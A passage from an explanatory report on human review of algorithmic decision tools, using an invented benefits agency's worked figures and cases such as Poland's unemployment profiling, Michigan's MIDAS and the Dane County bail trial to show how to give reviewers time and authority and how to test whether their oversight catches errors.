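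The severance case involved an unusual fact that the rules did not account for. A yellow light could not catch it because the rules still gave a clear answer. An organisation that adopts the traffic light system should therefore also adopt its process for reconsidering red cases.

The same freedom can hurt applicants. The adviser also described credit staff who turned down a sound customer because another borrower in the same line of business had once defaulted on a loan from the bank. The interviews don't show whether manual decisions were better overall, and the people who described them mostly valued human expertise. Banks can't easily find out either, because they see defaults only on loans they have granted (the selective labels problem), as the German report notes.

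### The 500 flags under each position

The invented benefits agency can use rough numbers to choose a role for its staff. Every figure is an assumption. As before, 100 of the 500 flags are wrong, a wrongful stop does 3 units of harm and a wrongful payment does 1. Staff time comes to 3 minutes per flag for exception-only review, 30 minutes for discretionary review and an hour for the counterpart role.

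| Position | Staff hours (assumed) | Wrong flags reversed (assumed) | Right flags reversed (assumed) | Resulting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Exception-only review | 25 | 20 | 5 | 80 × 3 + 5 = 245 |
| Discretionary review | 250 | 60 | 80 | 40 × 3 + 80 = 200 |
| Counterpart role | 500 | 75 | 60 | 25 × 3 + 60 = 135 |

Discretionary reviewers reverse more correct flags than wrong ones, but they still reduce harm by a third. This is only because leaving a wrong flag in place is treated as more harmful than reversing a correct one. If the two errors were equally bad, discretionary review would produce 120 units of harm, compared with 100 from no review and 85 each from exception-only review and the counterpart role.

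Let r be the harm of a wrongful stop when a wrongful payment does 1 unit. Exception-only review then produces 80r + 5 units and discretionary review 40r + 80. Discretionary review is better when

80r + 5 > 40r + 80,

which means that r has to exceed 75 / 40, or 1.875. A manager who thinks a wrongful stop is "somewhat worse" than a wrongful payment should work out whether that means 1.5 or 2.5, because the answer changes which position wins.

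The counterpart role comes out best in the table because the agency assumes the calls would lead officers to reverse 75 wrong flags and 60 right ones. If officers reversed only 50 wrong flags and still 60 right ones, the harm would be 50 × 3 + 60 = 210, and discretionary review would do less harm in half the hours. Even ignoring staff time, the calls are worth making only if they clear up at least 54 wrong flags. The number could easily fall below that if claimants don't answer the phone or can't prove what they say.

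Moving from exception-only review to the counterpart role takes 475 more staff hours and prevents 110 units of harm, which is about 4.3 hours per unit. The agency has to decide whether preventing harm equal to one wrongful payment is worth half a day of an officer's time. It should also replace the guesses in the table with results from test files whose correct answers it already knows.

### Combining the positions

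The agency doesn't have to treat all 500 people alike. Suppose 200 of the flags concern households that pay their rent from the benefit, and a wrongful stop does each of them 6 units of harm. For the other 300 people, who have savings or other income, it does 1 unit. If a fifth of the flags in each group are wrong, the first group has 40 wrong flags and the second has 60, and the average harm of a wrongful stop is still 3 units.

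The agency gives the first group the counterpart role and the second exception-only review, with the same success rates as in the table:

- In the first group, officers reverse 30 of the 40 wrong flags and 24 of the 160 right ones. The harm is 10 × 6 + 24 = 84 units, and the work takes 200 hours.
- In the second group, they reverse 12 of the 60 wrong flags and 3 of the 240 right ones. The harm is 48 + 3 = 51 units, and the work takes 15 hours.

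The total is 135 units, the same as if officers had called everyone, but the work takes 215 hours instead of 500. Discretionary review takes longer and produces a much worse result.

The saving harms the 48 people in the second group who wrongly lose money. They may have savings, but they have the same right to be heard as anyone else. In the EU, the agency would also need a legal basis for largely automating their cases. At the least, it should write to them before the payment stops, say which income it has counted, and make it easy to reply. The agency also has to know who belongs in which group, and a claimant who has just spent her savings will be in the wrong group until she can tell the agency.

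Another way to combine the positions is by stage, as the banks do. For the benefits agency, the order could be:

1. Software checks each flag for impossible dates, missing entries and other triggers, and an officer corrects what she can.
2. An officer reads the remaining files and records her own view. She continues the payment where the file already shows that the flag is wrong.
3. If she still intends to stop a payment, she contacts the claimant first.
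4. If the claimant objects to the final decision, a different officer takes over.

This saves calls to people whose files are enough to settle the question. If officers spend 250 hours reading and reverse 140 flags, as in the table, they have 360 calls left to make. At half an hour each, the calls bring the total to 430 hours. But an officer may have made up her mind by the time she calls, so she should write in her note what the claimant could say to change it.

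The tool's advice can be selective too. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hiring decisions in an invented task, with advice from one of several algorithms. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when unsure. They outperformed both unassisted participants and the best algorithm alone.

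Their model also lets the algorithm give no recommendation, which forces the person to decide. At the benefits agency, the tool could make no recommendation for claimants with irregular hours if officers judge those cases better without it. But the agency would need records of how officers decide without the tool, and those become harder to collect once everyone uses it.

### When to leave the tool out

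An inaccurate tool can still be useful, as the bird experiment shows, so a better test is whether staff decide better with it than without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) found in a randomised trial that a bail tool's recommendations did not make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model made the decisions less accurate. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the trial covered 1,891 cases and judges followed the tool about 70 percent of the time, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

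That finding covers one tool in one setting, and elsewhere most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The two findings support Green's proposal to test a tool with the staff who will use it before adopting it. If the test shows no benefit, a court has little reason to pay for the scores, and even less reason to pay reviewers to check them.

A tool can also be too unreliable for the consequences attached to it, even when a person reviews its output. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. It sent automated questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, and if nobody replied, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found that 93 percent of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44 percent of those a human had reviewed.

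The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the reviewers helped. But an error rate of 44 percent is far too high for accusations of fraud. At that rate, 220 of the benefits agency's 500 flags would be wrong, and stopping every flagged payment would do 660 units of harm, compared with 280 for ignoring every flag. An agency in that position should stop acting on the flags until it has a better tool.

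The right choice may also depend on how much staff time the agency can spend on review. Suppose a wrongful stop does 5 units of harm and a wrongful payment does 1. If the agency has only 25 staff hours a month, it can do exception-only review, which leaves 80 wrongful stops and 5 wrongful payments, or 80 × 5 + 5 = 405 units of harm. Ignoring all 500 flags would leave 400 wrongful payments, or 400 units, and take no staff time. With 500 hours, the agency could use the counterpart role, which would reduce the harm to 25 × 5 + 60 = 185 units and make the tool well worth using.

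## Giving staff the time, information and authority to disagree

Extra staff hours reduce harm only if officers use them to reverse wrong recommendations. Many reviewers who are free to override an output rarely do, often because of how their employer organises the work.

### One override in a hundred

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute, the algorithm used eight facts from registration, such as age, gender and disability, and 15 answers from a computer-based interview. The interview questions sounded open, but the answers came from fixed lists, with 22 options for the question about a person's main obstacle to returning to work.

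Clerks could accept or refuse the profile, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics showing that they changed it in just under 1 in 100 cases. The main reason was too little time to examine each case, but clerks also worried that their superiors would penalise them if anyone later challenged a decision.

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that the Polish clerks had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override the algorithm. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

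In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that the clerks were critical of the tool but reluctant to correct it openly, and that some worked around it. A clerk could, for example, steer someone towards answers that lead to a better profile. This may help that person, but it isn't recorded as an override, so the 1 percent figure probably understates how often clerks disagreed.

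Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, notes that earlier research focused on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on automated systems. In the Polish case, policy, organisation, professional factors and technology also shaped what clerks did. Warning clerks about automation bias would therefore have left much of the problem unsolved. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that the system gave unemployed people no right of appeal, so they could not easily correct a wrong profile either.

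If officers at the invented benefits agency overrode 1 percent of the 500 flags, they would reverse five. Even if all five overrides were correct, 95 people would still wrongly lose their payments.

### Time for the difficult files

The EDPS wants organisations to allow enough time for review, and says the amount depends on the question. A reviewer can confirm at a glance that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. Similarly, a benefits officer can spot a birth date in the future within seconds, but may need an hour to work out whether a payment counts as income.

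An average time per file does not show this difference. Suppose an officer has to finish 16 files in an eight-hour day, which gives her the 30 minutes per flag assumed earlier for discretionary review. Accepting a flag takes her 25 minutes. Overriding one takes 55, because she also has to find the evidence, correct the data and record her reason. She can override two flags and still finish on time, but a third would put her ten minutes over. With a fifth of the flags wrong, she should override about three on an average day.

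The agency could fix this by measuring the hours she spends on review instead of the files she completes. If payments continue until she has reviewed them, a backlog costs the agency some money, but claimants can still pay their rent. Targets that reward volume discourage careful review. The EDPS reports that many employees in Australia's Robodebt scheme processed debt notices without proper review, partly because performance targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

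### Information the tool did not use

More time is of little use to an officer who has only the information the tool used. In its draft guidance, which is meant as a design tool and not a checklist, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asks whether reviewers have, or can get, more information than the algorithm, and whether they can correct, add to or disregard the algorithm's data.

In one of its examples, a delivery company's algorithm uses the customer's rating to select complaints about drivers for investigation. A reviewer then reads the complaint and judges whether it is specific and serious, since a vague one may be an attempt to harass the driver. The reviewer can improve on the algorithm's selection because the text provides different evidence from the rating. To give officers at the benefits agency similar evidence, managers would need to provide the payslips behind an income figure, the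 date of each record, and a contact at the employer.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied reviewers who had no such advantage. Its experiment involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, describe how it worked:

1. They recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers knew how well each would do as an employee or borrower.
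2. They trained two kinds of model on these results. A "generic" model used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. A "fair" model left both out.
3. Each professional chose between two applicants, 12 times over, and earned more by picking the better worker or borrower. One group had no advice, another had the fair model's advice, and a third had the generic model's.

In the study reported in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the professionals saw the applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, the same information the generic model used. They followed even the strongest recommendations only 55 percent of the time, not much more than the 50 percent expected by chance, and they were just as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice.

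These reviewers often disagreed with the tool, but their choices were no better with its advice than without it. Without advice, they did about as well as if they had picked at random. Bankers with the generic model got back about 110 points per loan, and would have got 120 if they had always followed it.

Their disagreement did not reliably prevent discrimination either. Without advice, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The generic model pushed choices towards men and further away from Italians. The push towards men happened to offset the average preference for women, but male professionals went from favouring women to favouring men. With the fair model, German professionals still preferred German applicants.

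The applicants' tasks were artificial, and the professionals could not phone anyone or read a file, so the experiment is a poor guide to how a well-informed officer would perform. It is better evidence that allowing reviewers to override a discriminatory tool does not protect people when the reviewers have no other information.

### What the screen shows

The organisers had told the professionals what kind of model was advising them, and the generic model's advice included separate grades for gender and nationality. Those who used the generic model still rated it as no less fair than the other group rated the fair model, so showing reviewers a fault is evidently not enough to make them act on it.

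A precise number can also make a reviewer doubt sound evidence. In an example from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an interviewer concludes that a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the applicant a 9 for leadership. The interviewer may defer to the score because it is easier to explain than an impression, even though the interviewer has met the applicant and the algorithm has only analysed the cover letter. Displaying "based on writing style in the cover letter" next to the 9 would help.

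Explanations have helped in some experiments and done harm in others. The EDPS describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation, they chose the right treatment less often. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is simple, while Bansal and colleagues found that they can increase it. An explanation probably helps most when it gives the reviewer something to check. An officer can compare "second employer, record last updated in April" with the file, but she wouldn't know what to look up if the explanation were only "high income risk".

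The EDPS warns that even the colours of a display can lead a reviewer to accept a decision hastily. It recommends using plain language and showing no more information than the reviewer can take in. Besides hiding the output until the officer has noted her own view, the agency could make "continue payment" and "stop payment" equally prominent and leave both unselected.

The EDPS also uses the Durham police tool HART as an example of over-reliance. HART classed suspects as low, moderate or high risk, and custody officers made the final decision. The EDPS concludes that officers frequently followed HART, citing a 2019 Axios article which reported that its scores guided decisions about whether to charge suspects or release them onto a rehabilitation programme. This shows that HART influenced officers, as its designers intended, but not that officers followed it when it was wrong.

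Whatever happened in Durham, an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations should put in place the same safeguards it would use if the tool were deciding alone.

### Practising on known errors

Professional experience does not replace training on a particular tool. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023 and described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

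The EDPS recommends that training include real cases where the system failed and instructions for responding to the most common failures. Reviewers should also learn which type of error does more harm in their work, and what counts as a good decision when there is no single right answer. Training often omits this last point. In the Basque Country, police and judges who used a tool to predict serious partner violence reportedly had too little training to interpret its scores and were unsure how much weight to give them.

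The benefits agency could train officers on 50 old flags whose correct answers it knows. Ten would be wrong, the same proportion as in real work, so officers would practise accepting good flags as well as finding bad ones. A set made up entirely of errors might teach them to distrust every flag. For a known fault such as the miscounted holiday pay, training is only a stopgap until the designer repairs the tool.

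Staff also lose practice at catching errors when errors are rare. Operators of X-ray scanners face this problem, and the EDPS describes a technique called Threat Image Projection that inserts fictional weapons or other threats into the images at unpredictable moments. The operator learns at once whether she spotted or missed the item. A benefits agency could similarly mix invented files with real ones, as long as no invented decision reached a real person. Files are harder to fake convincingly than images, because an officer may check a file by telephoning the employer.

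### When the employer wants the tool followed

An officer with time, a payslip and good training may still believe that her managers want her to accept the flag. After the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with seven. Participants generally put their employer's priorities ahead of questioning its norms. Some were willing to accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

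The EDPS takes this as evidence that an organisation's culture can undermine oversight. The interviews support that, but they involved only a few volunteers. The experiment did not vary what the employer wanted, so it can't show how many more people would have rejected the discriminatory advice if their employer had told them to.

American health insurance provides a more direct, though disputed, example. UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. Suppose a member of staff has 20 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, or 400 days in total. A 1 percent margin is four days, so one patient who needs an extra week would exceed it.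 Staff might be allowed to disagree with the tool about any one patient, but they could not do so often.

UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. Patients' families sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge let their claims for breach of contract and of good faith go ahead and dismissed the others, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

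Authority can also be missing from the start. When the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set British students' grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, according to the EDPS.

An agency should put the officer's authority in writing and keep its targets consistent with it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asks on what grounds and in which ways reviewers may go against the algorithm, and whether it is clear what the organisation expects of them. These questions are a good outline for the document. A manager who wants fewer overrides should have to say so in a written instruction that others can challenge. A target for more overrides would be just as bad as a target for fewer, because officers could meet it by reversing correct flags.

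### What disagreeing costs the officer

The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend cases for immigration enforcement. According to press reports in 2024, officials had to give a written reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. The government said a person remained responsible for each decision.

A short written reason may seem a trivial burden, but its effect can be large. In the earlier rule for overriding a flag, a wrongful stop did 3 units of harm, a wrongful payment did 1, and p was the chance that the flag was wrong. Let D be what an override costs the officer personally, in the same units. It includes the extra work and the criticism she expects. She will now override only if

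3p > (1 − p) + D,

which is the same as

p > (1 + D) / 4.

If D is zero, she overrides the flag when it is more than 25 percent likely to be wrong. If the burden of overriding matters as much to her as a wrongful payment, D is 1 and the threshold rises to 50 percent. If D is 2, the threshold is 75 percent, and she will stop some payments she believes are probably lawful.

If accepting a flag takes as much effort to justify as rejecting it, the threshold returns to 25 percent, however much effort that is. This is another argument for asking officers to record a short reason either way. Requiring no reasons would also equalise the effort, but then the agency could not learn from the overrides.

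The fear of criticism for accepting or overriding a tool's recommendation is harder to equalise than the paperwork. According to the EDPS, reviewers may hesitate to override a tool because they worry about the consequences if it later proves right, and they can act freely only if they expect no open or implicit penalty for overriding it. The benefits agency could reasonably decide not to penalise officers for a mistaken override if they recorded a checkable reason. It should treat mistaken acceptances the same way, or officers will again have a reason to prefer one answer.

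### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A second reviewer is a popular remedy, and the EDPS describes two forms. The second person can check the first one's decision, or both can judge the case without seeing each other's view. Judging separately better protects against one reviewer influencing the other.

The benefit also depends on whose view prevails. In the earlier figures for discretionary review, officers reversed 60 percent of the wrong flags and 20 percent of the right ones, which left 200 units of harm. Suppose a second officer has the same success rates and makes her errors independently:

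- If either officer can override a flag, 16 wrongful stops remain and the two of them reverse 144 correct flags. The harm is 16 × 3 + 144 = 192 units.
- If both have to agree on an override, 64 wrongful stops remain and they reverse 16 correct flags. The harm is 64 × 3 + 16 = 208 units.

Adding a second officer changes little. The difference would be even smaller in practice, because two officers using the same screen would often make the same mistakes. The agency would probably gain more by giving one officer better information.

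The evidence for the other remedies is uneven:

| Remedy | Tested or only recommended |
|---|---|
| More time per case | Recommended. The EDPS cites research on time pressure in aviation, but no trial of longer reviews |
| Information the tool lacks | Recommended. Allegheny County's hotline workers, who could look up the correct records, compensated for many wrong scores, but nobody varied their access |
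| Explanations on the screen | Tested, with mixed results |
| Confidence scores | Recommended by the EDPS. In the lie detector experiment, people departed further from the more confident verdicts |
| Training on known failures | Tested. Research on process control found that it can reduce automation bias |
| Planted test cases | In use for X-ray screening. The EDPS gives no results for case files |
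| Written authority and protection from sanctions | Recommended. The Polish case shows the problem, but not that this solves it |

The lack of trials is a weak reason to delay changes that cost little and are unlikely to do harm. The benefits agency could start by asking officers for a one-line reason for every decision and no longer appraising them on how many files they finish. Longer reviews and second reviewers cost much more, so it would be wise to try them in one office first. More overrides alone would not show that a change had worked, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment constantly rejected advice without making better decisions.

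## Testing whether staff review works

After giving its officers more time and better information, an agency still has to find out whether they catch more errors. The override rate is the easiest number to collect, because software can count overrides without anyone reopening a file, but it is also easy to misread.

### What an override rate leaves out

In the earlier figures for exception-only review, officers at the invented benefits agency overrode 25 of the 500 flags, or 5 percent, and 20 of those overrides were correct. Officers who picked 25 flags at random would have the same override rate, but only about 5 of their overrides would be correct, because a fifth of the flags are wrong.

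A higher override rate is no better as evidence that staff review works. Under discretionary review, officers overrode 28 percent of the flags and were right in only 43 percent of those overrides (60 of 140). In the counterpart role, they overrode almost the same share, 27 percent, but were right in 56 percent of those overrides (75 of 135) and left a third less harm.

An auditor therefore needs two other numbers. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong flags that officers override, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct flags they override.

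| Type of review | Override rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Overriding at random | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Exception-only review | 5% | 20% | 1.25% |
| Discretionary review | 28% | 60% | 20% |
| Counterpart role | 27% | 75% | 15% |

If a reviewer can't tell wrong flags from right ones, her catch rate and false alarm rate will be equal on average, however often she overrides. A gap between the two rates is evidence that she can tell wrong flags from right ones. Whether the gap is wide enough to justify the review depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

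The override rate can still be a starting point for further investigation, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests. An officer who never overrides anything while her colleagues do is worth a closer look. But if she handles 50 flags a month and normally overrides 5 percent of them, she will have a month with no overrides about once a year by chance.

### Planting known errors

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure the share of errors that staff catch, and it also helps keep them in practice. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens compares this to mystery shopping.

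Suppose an officer receives 40 of these seeded errors over several months and catches 8, a catch rate of 20 percent. With only 40 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 36 percent, so a colleague who catches 14 of 40 may just have been luckier. If ten officers together catch 80 of 400, the interval narrows to about 16 to 24 percent, provided the officers are about equally good. The agency can therefore judge its review procedure long before it has enough data to rank individual officers fairly.

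The average can also hide which kinds of error get through. If all 8 errors the officer caught were birth dates in the future, and all 32 she missed were holiday pay counted as regular income, she is catching typing mistakes but missing the tool's main fault. The agency should report a separate catch rate for each type of error and seed the types that do the most harm.

Seeded tests can make reviewers look better at catching errors than they normally are, because the tests make errors more common. If a tool makes 5 errors in 500 flags, adding 40 seeded errors raises the number ninefold, and officers who keep finding mistakes will look harder for the next one. It is better to add a few seeded errors each month and wait longer for a result. The test files should include correct outputs too, or an officer could get a perfect score by overriding everything that looks like a test.

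Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question the algorithm openly. In Poland, a trainer reportedly told employment office staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". An agency should tell officers in advance that it plants errors, show them soon afterwards what they missed, and use the results to improve the screen or the instructions before it blames anyone.

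### Checking real decisions

Seeded tests cover only the errors somebody thought of. To find the others, the agency has to reopen real cases, including ones where the officer agreed with the tool.

Under exception-only review, investigators could check all 25 overrides and a random 50 of the 475 accepted flags. Suppose they find that 20 overrides were right and 8 of the 50 accepted flags were wrong. If the same share of all accepted flags, 16 percent, is wrong, officers missed about 76 errors and caught 20, or 21 percent of the total. Because the sample is small, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 13 and 37 percent. Repeating the check every month would narrow the range, and checking a separate sample of the 9,500 unflagged renewals would show what the tool misses.

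Investigators need better evidence than the officer had, such as a reply from the employer, or they may repeat her mistake.

In a blind second review, another officer decides the same case without seeing the algorithm's output or the first officer's decision. This measures consistency, but the raw agreement rate overstates it because officers sometimes agree by chance. If each officer stops payment in 72 percent of cases, two of them would agree about 60 percent of the time even if they decided at random. An agreement rate of 80 percent is therefore only halfway between chance and perfect consistency. Two officers can also agree because they made the same mistake, such as misreading holiday pay, so investigators should check some of the cases where officers agree as well as those where they differ.

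Successful appeals are harder to interpret because their number also depends on how many people appeal. Suppose officers leave 80 wrongful stops in place and one claimant in ten appeals successfully, producing 8 successful appeals. If the agency writes clearer letters and two in ten appeal successfully, the number doubles to 16 although the review is no worse. The reasons appeals succeed are more useful. If the decisive fact was already in the file, the officer should have found it. If only the claimant knew it, that suggests someone should have phoned her.

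The agency should break its results down by group too, but equal override rates don't prove equal treatment. Suppose 250 of the flags concern people born in the country, 250 concern immigrants, and officers override 5 percent in each group. If the tool is wrong about 30 people born in the country and 70 immigrants, and officers catch 10 errors in each group, they catch 33 percent of the errors in the first group and 14 percent in the second. Immigrants would face 60 of the 80 remaining wrongful stops.

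### Hiding the output at random

None of these tests shows whether the output changed the reviewer's decision. An officer who agrees with 95 percent of flags may be deferring to the tool, or she may have reached the same conclusions on her own. To find out, the agency can show her the output in a randomly chosen set of cases and hide it in the rest.

Ben-Michael and colleagues, including Kosuke Imai, did this in the Dane County, Wisconsin, bail trial mentioned earlier. A judge decided whether to release people without payment or require cash bail. A tool scored each person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a violent one, and turned the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

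The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 716 of 948 cases (76 percent) when it was visible and in 659 of 943 cases (70 percent) when it was hidden. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. An auditor who had only the 76 percent figure might overestimate the tool's influence on the court.

The researchers also wanted to know whether the judge made fewer mistakes with the tool. Random assignment let them get round the selective labels problem, as an example with invented numbers for two groups of 1,000 people shows:

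| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released without payment and behaved well | 600 | 615 |
| Released without payment and offended | 150 | 145 |
| Required to pay, behaviour if released unknown | 250 | 240 |

The groups were formed at random, so on average both contain the same number of people, W, who would behave well if released. The judge unnecessarily required cash bail from W − 600 people without the tool and W − 615 with it, which is 15 fewer whatever the value of W. With the tool, the judge also released 5 fewer people who went on to offend, so the tool prevented 20 mistakes in total.

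In the real trial, seeing the recommendation did not make the judge more accurate, and the judge showed no sign of getting better at overriding it correctly. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that showing the recommendation only where it seemed most useful, mainly for people with several high scores, would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point.

The tool alone did worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required unnecessary cash bail more often. An agency needs to compare the tool alone with the reviewer to decide whether to keep the reviewer, and to compare her decisions with and without the tool's output to decide whether to keep showing it to her. The trial used interim data from one judge, so it is more useful as an example of how to run such a test than as evidence of what other courts would find.

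The benefits agency could copy the design by mixing flagged and unflagged renewals, hiding the recommendation for a random half of them, and having investigators determine the right answer for a sample. An officer would still decide every case. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens similarly suggests that reviewers regularly decide a case without the algorithm.

### When reviewers get used to the tool

A trial like this assumes that seeing the tool's output in one case doesn't affect how the reviewer decides the next one. That may stop being true over time, because reviewers can come to trust a tool that is usually right, tire of one that keeps raising false alarms, or learn where it goes wrong.

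Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 had dealt with such changes. They define four effects that a trial should separate. Suppose the benefits agency measures the share of correct decisions in four groups of officers after six months:

| Officers | Correct decisions |
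|---|---|
| Never saw the output | 70% |
| See it today for the first time | 78% |
| Have seen it all along | 74% |
| Saw it until yesterday, and work without it today | 66% |

The *global effect* compares officers who have always had the tool with those who never had it, and here it is a gain of 4 percentage points. The *immediate effect* of seeing the output for the first time is a gain of 8 points. The *habituation effect* of repeated use is a loss of 4 points. The *skilling effect* compares officers who have just lost the tool with those who never had it, and is also a loss of 4 points.

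An agency that measured only the global effect would correctly conclude that the tool helps, but it would not notice that half the initial benefit has gone, or that its officers now do worse than before whenever the system is down. In such a case, Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular refresher training or showing advice only where it is most useful. They also recommend interviews to find out whether officers have started to trust the tool too much or to ignore it, which can't be learned from the numbers. If the tool does harm at first and helps later, officers should practise before they use it on real people.

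Hiding the output case by case can't separate these effects without further assumptions, and it can also give a wrong estimate of the global effect. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, a reviewer agrees with the tool more often the more she has seen of it. Suppose constant use would raise her agreement by 20 percentage points. If the agency hides half the outputs, her agreement rises by only about 10 points, so she is more independent during the trial than she will be when she sees every output.

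If the tool is right 80 percent of the time, that trial would underestimate the long-run gain in correct decisions by 6 percentage points, because a reviewer who agrees more often with a mostly accurate tool is right more often overall. But she also catches fewer of the tool's errors, so the agency should separately track the share she catches.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising the officers instead of the cases. Some always see the output, some never do, some start at different times, and some stop at different times. This can take a lot of staff. In their simulations of growing trust, when earlier exposure had a strong influence, the staggered design needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case hiding. When the influence was weak, it needed about 3,700. Officers who share a room also influence each other, so a trial may need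 to randomise whole offices.

An agency with ten officers can't run such a trial, but it can give them a few seeded errors every month and track whether the catch rate falls over the year. It can also have them decide some files without the tool to see whether they still can. These checks would reveal a serious decline, but they wouldn't show whether it came from habituation or from another change, such as a new kind of claimant.

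### A test for each position

The three positions promise different things, so an auditor should test each one against its own promise.

| Position | What to measure | Most useful tests | Sign that review is a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception-only review | Whether officers detect errors | Seeded anomalies, and random checks of accepted flags | Officers accept files with impossible dates |
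| Discretionary review | Whether decisions are right and consistent | Blind second review, and hiding the output at random | Officers' decisions change when the output does, although the file is the same |
| Counterpart role | Whether contact produces new facts and changes results | Decisions recorded before and after each call | Claimants prove new facts and the result stays the same |

Under exception-only review, a low catch rate for errors that look ordinary counts against the manager who chose that position, not against the officer.

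An auditor can test the counterpart role mostly by counting what officers learn from claimants and what they do with it. Suppose officers intend to stop payment on 360 flags, 40 of which are wrong, and phone each claimant first. In 90 calls they hear a relevant fact that was not in the file. They confirm it in 45 cases and change the result in 30, and investigators later find that 24 of the changes were right. The calls have caught 24 of the 40 remaining errors. The auditor should also ask about the 15 cases in which an officer confirmed a relevant fact and changed nothing. There may be a good legal reason for each, but if officers hear claimants without having the power to act on what they learn, these cases would reveal it.

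### When to review less

If a tool and its reviewers do well for long enough, an organisation will want to review fewer cases. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. Since October 2026, an app from the company Nolla Health has been allowed to prescribe eight acne creams and gels without a doctor writing the prescription. The state reduces human review in stages, as described in HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*:

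1. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. The state's rules call for two independent physicians.
2. For the next 400 patients, the app sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly afterwards. To reach this stage, the company needs at least 95 percent agreement between physicians and the app, and no missed "hard stops". These are conditions, such as pregnancy or severe acne, in which the app must not prescribe.
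3. After that, physicians check a sample of at least 10 percent each month, as well as every reported side effect or disagreement.

The plan has several strengths. The pilot's progress depends on its results, and a severe adverse event returns it to full review. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The state's medical licensing board chose the physician who oversees the reviews. Nolla's chief medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch.

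But 95 percent agreement means an override rate of 5 percent or less, so it has the same weakness as any other override rate. Physicians who approved everything without looking would produce 100 percent agreement and move the app to the next stage sooner. The state requires independent auditors to stress-test the software's safeguards, and it would make sense to test the physicians in the same way. The physicians could choose a treatment before seeing the app's choice, or receive a few prescriptions that are deliberately wrong.

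The requirement of no missed hard stops is also weaker than it sounds, because only patients with a hard-stop condition can reveal a miss. If ten of the early patients have one, an app that misses one in four such patients would still have about a 6 percent chance of catching all ten.

Monthly samples can miss rare errors for a long time. Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and two of them are dangerous. A random sample of 100 has a 19 percent chance of including at least one of the two, so finding the first would take about five months on average. If the app wrote 50 prescriptions a month, a 10 percent sample would be five files, so a fixed minimum number would be safer than a percentage.

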